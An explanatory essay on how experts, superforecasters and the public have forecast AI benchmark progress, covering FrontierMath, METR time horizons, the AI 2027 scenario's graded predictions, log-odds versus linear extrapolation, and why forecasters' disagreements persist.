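The best FrontierMath score was 19% when the experts made their forecasts in 2025. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 50%, and only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. Todd, who also sits on the panel, had forecast 97% for 2030 and describes the later score of 94% as more than three years early. Some of the rise may come from corrections to the test, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

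LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 matched the experts' 2030 forecast for the benchmark just after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that there were only 15 hard problems, so the model's score of 33% means it solved five. With so few problems, that score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

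Superforecasters expected a time horizon of 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and the public expected 3 hours. METR published its 3.1-hour measurement three days before the survey closed.

Experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given probabilities of 21% to 44% to the scores that models later reached on three benchmarks, while superforecasters had given them 7% to 20%. The two groups were not cautious about all technology, since both expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

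### The wager on Olympiad gold

Forecasters in the tournament also predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters put the probability of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. A little earlier, in late 2021, the AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were debating whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden. Christiano, who expected gradual progress, put the probability of gold by 2025 at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%.

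AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this a probability of about 16%, and Christiano about 8%. The event changes their relative credibility by the ratio of these probabilities, so someone who had trusted both equally should now trust Yudkowsky's view about twice as much as Christiano's on this evidence. The same calculation favors Yudkowsky over the superforecasters by about seven to one.

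The result is weaker evidence about the original debate, because either fast, steady progress or a sudden jump could have produced a gold medal by 2025.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders have often erred in the other direction. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, along with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site selects the loudest predictions, so its low success rate does not describe company leaders in general. Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

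Independent forecasters have also sometimes overestimated the pace of progress. In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%. By the last estimate, it had fallen to 42.4%, close to the actual score of 40.7%.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made so many numerical predictions that its authors could measure how far off its overall speed was. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated a pace for each quantity. A pace of 50% means that progress was half as fast as the scenario had it. Overall, they found a pace of about 65%, which they raised to about 75% in July 2026 when more data had come in. To convert a date in the scenario, one can use:

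new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025)/pace

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

The grade depends on how one averages the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions into categories before averaging, which gave an average pace of about 65% in their February analysis. Without the grouping, it would have been 75%. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at 66% of the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified were well behind it.

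### Which stretch of the trend to extend

When progress has sped up, forecasters have to decide whether the faster pace will last. The record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP's spring survey opened. By the end of 2026, it would reach 3.7 hours if it doubled every 196 days, METR's long-run doubling time, or 5.6 hours if it doubled every 135 days, one analyst's estimate for 2025. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours is close to the first figure, and Todd's forecast of six hours is close to the second.

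Todd was slower to accept the new pace at first. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, and many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. This was a reasonable response to the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued.

The experts also seem to have expected a slowdown. Their median date for a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. At the growth rate implied by the experts' forecast for the end of 2026, models would reach that horizon in September 2027. The two expert medians need not come from the same people, but only a large slowdown would make them consistent.

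### Straight lines and log-odds

Two people can agree on the trend and still disagree because they use different scales. Suppose that a benchmark score rises from 2% to 10% in a year. On a straight line, it gains another eight points each year. The alternative is to extend its log-odds:

log-odds = log(score/(1 − score))

An increase in score from 2% to 10% raises the odds from 2:98 to 10:90, a factor of 5.4. If the log-odds rise by this same amount every year, the odds multiply by 5.4 every year.

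| Years from now | Straight line | Equal steps in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 38% |
| 2 | 26% | 77% |
| 3 | 34% | 95% |

The straight line takes ten years to reach 90%, while equal steps in log-odds take about two years and seven months.

The log-odds forecast is also very sensitive to the low starting score. On a benchmark of 100 questions, 2% means two correct answers. The forecast for next year would be 55% if the first model had got one right, and 29% if it had got three right. The straight-line forecast would change by only one percentage point in either case.

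Whether log-odds or raw scores work better for forecasting depends on how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. In the item-response formula, a model's log-odds of answering a single question correctly rise linearly with its ability. If all the questions are about equally hard, the log-odds of the total score also rise linearly. But if their difficulties are spread evenly over a wide range, a steadily improving model solves them at a steady rate, so its raw score rises in a nearly straight line until few questions remain unsolved.

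Forecasts for FrontierMath depend on both the scale and the starting score. The best score was 2% in late 2024 and 40.7% a year later. Extending that rise by nine months gives 70% if the trend is linear in percentage points and 91% if it is linear in log-odds. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%. However, OpenAI had announced 24% for its o3 model in December 2024. Starting from that score gives 53% in percentage points and 55% in log-odds, so changing the scale hardly improves the forecast.

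Todd says another reason forecasts were too slow is that he had treated an increase from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Equal steps in log-odds are almost the same as equal multiples at low scores, but they differ at high scores, because a score of 60% cannot double.

### What counts as success

Forecasters who count repeated attempts start from a higher score than those who count single runs. Epoch AI found that models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once, at a time when the best single run had solved 29%.

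The hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro show the same effect on a smaller scale. Before the experts made their forecasts, the four best models had each solved one of the 15 problems, and together they had solved three. A forecaster who looked at one model would have started from 7%, and one who pooled all four from 20%.

Forecasters also disagree about what a question means. LEAP's question about Millennium problems counted cases where AI "substantially" assisted. Panelists with high forecasts tended to include any meaningful speed-up of human work, while those with low forecasts usually required a contribution that people could not have made without AI. Some panelists with low forecasts also pointed out that the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, which they thought made early dates nearly impossible whatever AI could do.

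The kind of number a survey asks for can also cause confusion. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress, then asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. The average answer was 23%, which is a predicted share of panelists but can be mistaken for the probability of rapid progress. A respondent who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

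### How far away new problems seem

High scores on questions with known answers are weak evidence that a model can solve open problems if the two kinds of problem are very different. One mathematician on the panel wrote that models could get novel results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. Another panelist thought that only a new kind of AI could produce insights that do not come from recombining learned patterns. Panelists with high forecasts mostly expected ordinary improvements to be enough, especially with proof checkers and human help.

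The larger the gap in difficulty that forecasters assume between benchmark questions and open problems, the later the date they predict. On FrontierMath, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 3.5 between late 2024 and late 2025, from a starting score of 2%. If ability at open problems rises at the same rate, models will reach a given score on them one year later than on FrontierMath for a gap of 3.5 units, and ten years later for a gap of 35. Someone who thinks that current methods can never produce the required insight has in effect assumed an infinite gap, so no benchmark score will change their forecast.

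In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025), a security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, doubted that anyone could say exactly where such a gap begins. He noted that most new work, including some of his own recent papers, applies old ideas to different problems. This weakens the claim that models can't do anything new, but it does not show how many old ideas a particular problem needs, or whether old ideas are enough to solve it.

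### Choosing a comparison from history

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases they think resemble the future one. Many LEAP panelists with low forecasts noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. But a single success is weak evidence about a rate. If solutions come independently, it is compatible with anything from one every 4.5 years to one every thousand years. Those mathematicians also worked without much help from AI, so their record is relevant only if AI does not change the rate.

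Carlini compares AI with two technologies that lead to opposite expectations. In computer chips, each generation helped engineers design the next, and progress continued for decades. In spaceflight, NASA's share of the American federal budget rose from 0.1% to about 4% in seven years, and people landed on the Moon soon afterwards. Then its share fell by half and never recovered. A forecaster in the 1960s who extended the trend would have expected a Moon base within a few years.

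The comparison with chips fits if models help to build better models, and the comparison with NASA fits if progress depends mainly on spending that investors may withdraw. Forecasters could test whether these conditions hold instead of arguing about which history is more similar. METR's finding that AI has already sped up Anthropic's research supports the comparison with chips, but it does not rule out a later fall in investment.

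### Stale entries and private information

A site's combined forecast can be out of date because some users never update their entries, as on the Metaculus question about the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose 60 people enter 2045 and never return, while 40 others change their forecasts to 2030. The unweighted median is still 2045, although every active forecaster now predicts 2030. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces this problem but does not remove it when few people return.

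Old data can have a similar effect. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, 421 people forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The survey page gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast about $14 billion from the older figure and $19 billion from the newer one. Actual revenue reached $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure would explain about a third of that person's error.

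Developers also know things about their unreleased models that outsiders do not. When OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score, survey respondents' forecasts went from too low to slightly too high. People at OpenAI must have known about the score before the announcement.

A larger revision followed METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now all expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the model's most bullish user, had previously estimated a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029.

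Hints from companies are harder to use than audited evidence because companies benefit from optimism. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the company was close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within 18 months. Some LEAP panelists treated his statement as their best evidence, while others dismissed statements by companies with a stake in the matter. The first announced solution came from OpenAI, two months after the 18 months ended.

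### What debate and shared evidence changed

In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether careful discussion could narrow disagreement about AI risk. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about the risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants debated for several weeks and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

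Neither group changed its forecast much. At the end, the median concerned participant still gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The participants found useful test questions, but they expected the answer to one of the best to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts were much closer for a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, so much of their disagreement was about how soon AI could have such effects.

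The study concerned catastrophe, which depends on much more than what models can do. People also interpret capability scores differently, although new scores arrive every few weeks and should make capability forecasts easier to reconcile. Asked about progress up to 2030, one LEAP expert called the previous three years "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems. Another saw no reason in much the same period to expect rapid progress, and a third called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

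LEAP also found that experts' views changed little after several months of shared news. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. The average expert rating rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Most participants moved by less than a point, while 15% raised their ratings by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

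METR (2025) worked with the Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters to find out where the disagreement lies. Participants supposed that AI had matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, then estimated how likely AI progress was to more than triple in speed. Since everyone started from the same imagined result, any remaining disagreement was about what follows from it.

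Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has a similar disagreement with Ege Erdil, who expects general AI to take decades. Epoch AI attributes a large part of it to their different views on how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards general AI. Higher benchmark scores won't settle that question, because both forecasters could have predicted them.

Forecasters can each explain the same result in their own way, so shared data would narrow their disagreement more if they agreed beforehand on what each result would mean. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that the recent pace of progress will last and another gives 90%, and they agree that a certain result is twice as likely if it lasts as if it doesn't. Seeing that result would move them to 18% and 95%. Five independent results of the same strength would move them to 78% and 99.7%.

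Uncertainty would remain even if the experts agreed. Across the LEAP questions that asked for a range, disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the total variance, and each forecaster's own uncertainty accounted for 49%. If everyone adopted the same central forecast but stayed as uncertain as before, the standard deviation would fall by only 30%.

### How Carlini changed his mind

Results changed Carlini's view of language models more than debate did. Looking back at his talks from about 2018 to 2021, he found he had dismissed the models as toys with no practical use. He kept this view through GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM, even when PaLM could explain jokes. He changed his mind after models did things he had thought impossible and became extremely useful in his own work.

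He had expected next-word prediction to fail after a few paragraphs and thought it would never give a model any internal picture of the world. By 2025, he could no longer name a definite limit. He still suspected that something would eventually stop rapid progress, but admitted he had no evidence. He therefore thought models might surpass experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or might improve only in ordinary ways.

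He advises sceptics to write down now the least impressive result that would change their minds. A solution to P versus NP would be too safe a choice, since it would impress anyone. One possible lasting limit he suggested was that models could not generate new knowledge, although he warned that "new" was hard to define. The mathematical results of 2026 were new knowledge by any reasonable definition. Optimists could similarly name a score and a date, and accept that progress had slowed if models had not reached that score by then.

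### Trusting a past record

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, where predicting little change is usually right. On the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, their caution made them less accurate than the experts. Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts gave considerably more accurate predictions, but these still did not beat extending the trend.

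In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was also almost uncorrelated with how pessimistic they were about long-term risks this century. Similarly, in the survey about 2025, those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted results on the AI research benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. Forecasters' records on benchmarks are therefore little help in choosing between their dates for more general abilities.

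Luck can produce some of the best forecasting records. If each of the 421 people in that survey had a 1% chance of getting an excellent score by luck, about four would get one. The questions were also related, since fast AI progress raises scores on most benchmarks, so being right about five of them may reflect one good guess about the overall pace. Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, yet the time-horizon forecast she made the following January looked much too low within two months.

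A forecaster's good record is more informative when the new question needs the same skill. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves and agents working in teams, but wrongly predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological networks. Nardo concludes that extending technical trends gave forecasters like Kokotajlo an advantage they lack in politics and culture.

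Progress on open problems in mathematics depends partly on trends in computation and partly on ideas that no trend describes. A forecaster who has correctly predicted several benchmark scores has shown that they can judge the overall pace of progress, but not how far a new problem lies beyond the tested ones. To earn trust on that, they would need a record of correctly predicting which unsolved tasks the next models would and would not solve.

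Judging current models accurately is a different skill from predicting what later models will do. In August 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he suspected that language models might be the wrong tool for the job. He still thinks he was probably right about their performance at the time. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that AI forecasters were close to human performance, and AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, including first.
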